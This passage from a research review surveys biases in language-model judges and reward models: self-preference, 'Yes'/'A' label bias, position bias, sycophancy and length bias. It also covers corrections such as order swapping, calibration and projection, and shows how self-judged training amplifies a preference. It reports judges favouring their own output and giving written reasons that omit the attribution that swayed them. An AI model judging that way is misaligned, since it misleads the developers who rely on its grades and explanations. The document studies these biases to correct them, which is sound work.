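Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, used a similar design with 12 models that write and grade image captions. They adjusted for how high each judge's grades generally were and how good each writer's captions were. After this adjustment, all 12 models graded their own captions higher than the average judge did, in one case by about three standard deviations. Some related models also gave each other's captions higher grades, possibly because they shared components and training data. Combining the grades of several judges reduced these preferences without making the grades less accurate.

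### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality before the judge saw the replies. Two models outside the experiment graded the replies of 20 models to 100 requests. Each of the 20 then compared its own replies with others whose grades were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, in both orders. Their measure is

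self-preference = P(picks its own reply in both orders) − P(picks a given reply in both orders, when neither is its own).

The second term is a baseline that accounts for how often each judge sticks to a choice. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own reply both times in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229, so it favoured other models' replies. Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own replies, nine favoured other models' replies, and three showed no significant preference.

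The baseline doesn't correct for any appeal that the two grading models missed. If LongCat's replies have such appeal, other judges would pick them too, but LongCat's picks would still raise its self-preference score. This could only be ruled out with other judges' verdicts on the same pairs, which Awuni's measure uses and Yang's doesn't. The negative scores are harder to explain this way, unless the grading models overrated Claude's replies.

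To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better reply separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. This lowered self-preference by 31.5% on average. The idea is that a familiar style can sway an overall impression more easily than five specific comparisons.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

Chae and colleagues had ten models choose story ingredients, such as a character or an event, instead of writing. Each model chose 20 from the same list of 200 sentences. All ten then graded the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

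Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average grade than the other judges' selections, GPT-5.5 by 0.86 points. But Kimi K2.6, which favoured its own selections most, had also made selections that nearly every judge graded highly. When Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same grades, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points.

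Then they told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. The label "your own selection" produced grades 0.43 points higher than the label "another language model". Whether the label was true made no detectable difference. Most judges raised the grades of selections labelled as their own and lowered the grades of the rest. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall grade by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility grade by about 0.1.

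They argue that the blind result counts against familiarity as an explanation, because each model's selections follow a recognisable pattern and should be familiar to it. The evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because all the models chose from the same sentences. No selection contained wording the model had written itself, and the link with probability that Awuni and colleagues found was in the wording. The two studies are compatible if self-preference comes from both familiar phrases and what the judge believes about the author.

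A developer can avoid the second source of bias by not telling the judge who wrote the text. Asking the judge for a written critique may not reveal the bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad and Asgari (2026) told six judges that a text came from an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. The judges favoured text attributed to an expert most, followed by a human, a language model and an unknown source, but their written reasons almost never mentioned the attribution.

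### A leaning towards "Yes" or "A"

A model can also favour an answer word before it has read the case. Suppose a judge reads reply A about the novel and gives "Yes, this is good advice" a probability of 0.7. That looks like approval. But when the developer leaves the reply blank and asks the same question, "Yes" gets 0.8. A simple correction divides the odds for the case by the odds for the empty input:

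(0.7 / 0.3) / (0.8 / 0.2) = 2.33 / 4 = 0.58.

Odds of 0.58 correspond to a probability of 0.58 / 1.58 = 0.37. The judge was less likely to answer "Yes" with the reply than without one, so the corrected verdict is "No".

The log of a verdict's odds is (U_Yes − U_No)·h, so the correction amounts to

(U_Yes − U_No)·(h − h_empty).

This adjustment subtracts the same number from every reply's log-odds, so it never changes the order of replies to the same question. It doesn't help a developer who picks the reply with the highest probability of "Yes". It matters when she accepts every reply with a probability above 0.5, or when the model chooses between two replies by answering "A" or "B", because a bias towards "A" can change which reply wins.

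The correction can also do harm if the judge's 80% prior for "Yes" is accurate because 80% of the replies it sees are good. The correct prior odds are then 4, the reply's text contributes a likelihood ratio of 0.58, and Bayes' rule multiplies them to give odds of 2.33, which is a probability of 0.7. The original 0.7 was therefore right, and the correction discards accurate information about the base rate. The correction also has little effect on judges that write out their reasoning first, because their verdict probabilities are usually extreme. Dividing the odds by 4 only lowers a probability of 0.999 to 0.996.

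An empty input may not reveal how a judge treats real text. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judges two identical replies, so the right verdict was a tie. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie in all 40 trials with ordinary text but picked a winner in all 80 trials with blank replies. Those 80 trials repeated only two prompts, so they are weak evidence about blank inputs in general, but they do show that using verdicts on blank replies to correct verdicts on ordinary text can add a bias that wasn't there.

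Identical replies aren't a reliable test either. Usami and colleagues also wrote pairs of replies that met the same requirements in different words. On these pairs, the same Llama model stopped declaring ties. In 58 of 60 pairs, it picked the same position when the order was swapped, so it chose a different reply each time.

### Swapping the order

The better remedy for comparisons is to measure the label bias on each case by running the comparison in both orders. Let q be the judge's real preference for the first reply, in log-odds, and b its bias towards the label "A". The log-odds of "A" are q + b in the original order and −q + b after the swap, because "A" then stands for the other reply. Subtracting the second value from the first and halving the result gives q, because b cancels.

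Suppose "A" gets a probability of 0.9 in the original order and 0.8 after the swap. The odds for the reply originally labelled "A" are then 9 in the first order and 1/4 in the second. Their geometric mean is 1.5, so the corrected probability for that reply is 0.6. The judge's bias towards "A" was much stronger than its preference between the replies. The method works whether the judge favours the letter or whichever reply comes first, provided the bias is equally strong in both orders.

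When a judge returns only a verdict, a developer can count a pair as a tie if swapping the order of the replies changes the winner, but this may leave few verdicts. In Awuni's panel, the winner changed for 55.4% of pairs. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that independently picks its preferred reply with probability p each time gives conflicting verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. The Gemma judge reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, as it would if it ignored the content and picked the first reply 88% of the time. With such a judge, swapping removes the advantage of coming first, but it can't recover a preference that barely affected the verdicts.

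Stricter instructions can also make a judge miss real differences between replies. Usami and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B to apply a stricter standard before choosing a winner. When the replies were equally good, the share of verdicts that picked a winner fell from 25.8% to zero. But when one reply met one more requirement than the other, the share of correct choices fell from 94% to 50%, because the judge declared ties instead.

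### Which of these biases scalar heads share

A scalar head scores one reply at a time and outputs a number instead of words, so it can't favour the answer "Yes" or the first of two replies. It can still have most of the other biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined four recent scalar-head reward models and an older one.

| Bias | What they found | Does removing one direction help? |
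|---|---|---|
| Length | Recent models mark down long correct answers, and the older one rewards length | Yes |
| Overconfidence | Accuracy falls by 22.6 points on average when the correct answer sounds unsure | Yes |
| Order of options within a question | Accuracy depends on where the correct option stands | For some models |
| Sycophancy | Models favour a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases where they would otherwise be right | Not without side effects |
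| Style of particular language models | Weak correlations with reward, about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles | Unlikely |

The correction in the last column uses the hidden representation. For length, Fein and colleagues average h over long correct answers and over short ones, and take the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then remove this direction from every reply's representation. Since the score is u·h, the new score is

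u·h − (p·h)(u·p).

The last term is large when the network represents the reply as long and the scoring layer's output depends heavily on length. One Llama-based model chose the correct answer over a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was short, but only 56.2% when it was long. The correction raised the second figure to 75.5% and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 almost the same.

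Sycophancy is harder to remove because agreeing with the user is often right. The correction also weakened the reward model's desirable preference for agreeing with users who have the correct answer. For style, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a reply is under one language model than under a group of others, which leaves out wording that is probable under all of them. Their averages ignore whether correlations are positive or negative, so they don't show whether reward models favour the style of their own base models.

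Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran the same tests on judges with scalar heads and judges that answer in text. They changed pairs of replies in ways that shouldn't matter, usually to make the worse reply more attractive, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. They conclude that scalar heads are more vulnerable to cues about gender and race. In the race test, one scalar-head model got 55% of its previously correct verdicts wrong.

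However, their judges differ in size and training. One comparison keeps the base model the same: Qwen3-8B, simply prompted for a verdict, against a Skywork scalar head built on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong.

| Irrelevant change | Verdict in words | Scalar head |
|---|---|---|
| Longer worse reply | 41.2 | 12.5 |
| Attractive formatting | 22.4 | 22.2 |
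| Confident tone | 17.7 | 7.0 |
| Agreement with the user | 26.9 | 10.5 |
| Gender of the author mentioned | 21.7 | 19.0 |
| Race of the author mentioned | 29.5 | 18.0 |
| Order of the replies | 45.8 | – |
| "90% of people" prefer the worse reply | 21.7 | – |
| "Wait, let me think" between the replies | 7.1 | – |

The scalar head did better than the other judge, or about as well, on every test that applies to it, including the gender and race tests. This doesn't show that the scalar format itself is fairer, because Skywork's developers trained the scalar head on millions of curated preference pairs, while the other judge had no training for the task. The comparison suggests that good labels can remove much of the bias a model inherits, though they didn't reduce the preference for attractive formatting.

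The gender and race tests also have a flaw. They add a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better reply. An AI assistant wouldn't normally begin an answer that way, so a judge might mark the reply down because the sentence is out of place.

The biases in the last three rows occur only when a judge sees two replies together. A judge that answers "Yes" or "No" about one reply avoids them too, but still favors one of those words.

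### Training on one's own verdicts

A small preference can grow when a model's verdicts become its own training data. Suppose a judge adds γ ln π to the reward, where π is the current policy, and people consider two answers equally good. If each round starts from the previous round's policy and β sets the penalty for moving away from it, one round gives

π_new ∝ π_old^(1 + γ/β),

and K rounds raise the original probabilities to the power (1 + γ/β)^K. If the judge instead remains a copy of the original model, the power is only 1 + Kγ/β. With γ/β at 0.2, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.60 against 0.40 develops as follows.

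| Rounds | Judge updated with the policy | Judge kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The first round looks harmless in both columns. After ten rounds, the model that judges itself almost never gives the second answer, even though nobody preferred the first. Real training won't follow this formula exactly, and γ may change during it.

The experimental evidence is less direct. Chae and colleagues cite *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) for the finding that self-preference grows when a model repeatedly revises its own answers, which changes the answers but not the model's weights.

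When all the candidates come from the model itself, a preference for familiar wording favours the most typical one, while a general preference for its own output affects them all equally. Ten rounds of this would push a model's advice about the novel towards its most common phrases and the advice that usually comes with them. If the developer adds replies from people or other models for variety, self-preference matters again, because the judge may reject those replies for being unfamiliar.

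Filtering the verdicts by confidence, as in *GRAM-R²*, won't remove such a consistent preference. Shao and colleagues could correct a model that was too lenient with its own proofs because they had a separate verifier, trained on experts' grades. For judging advice to a friend, the nearest equivalent is a judge from another model family or new labels from people in each round. A judge from another family has its own preference for familiar text, however. GPT-3.5 preferred text to which Llama 2 assigned high probability, which suggests that the two judges' preferences would partly overlap.
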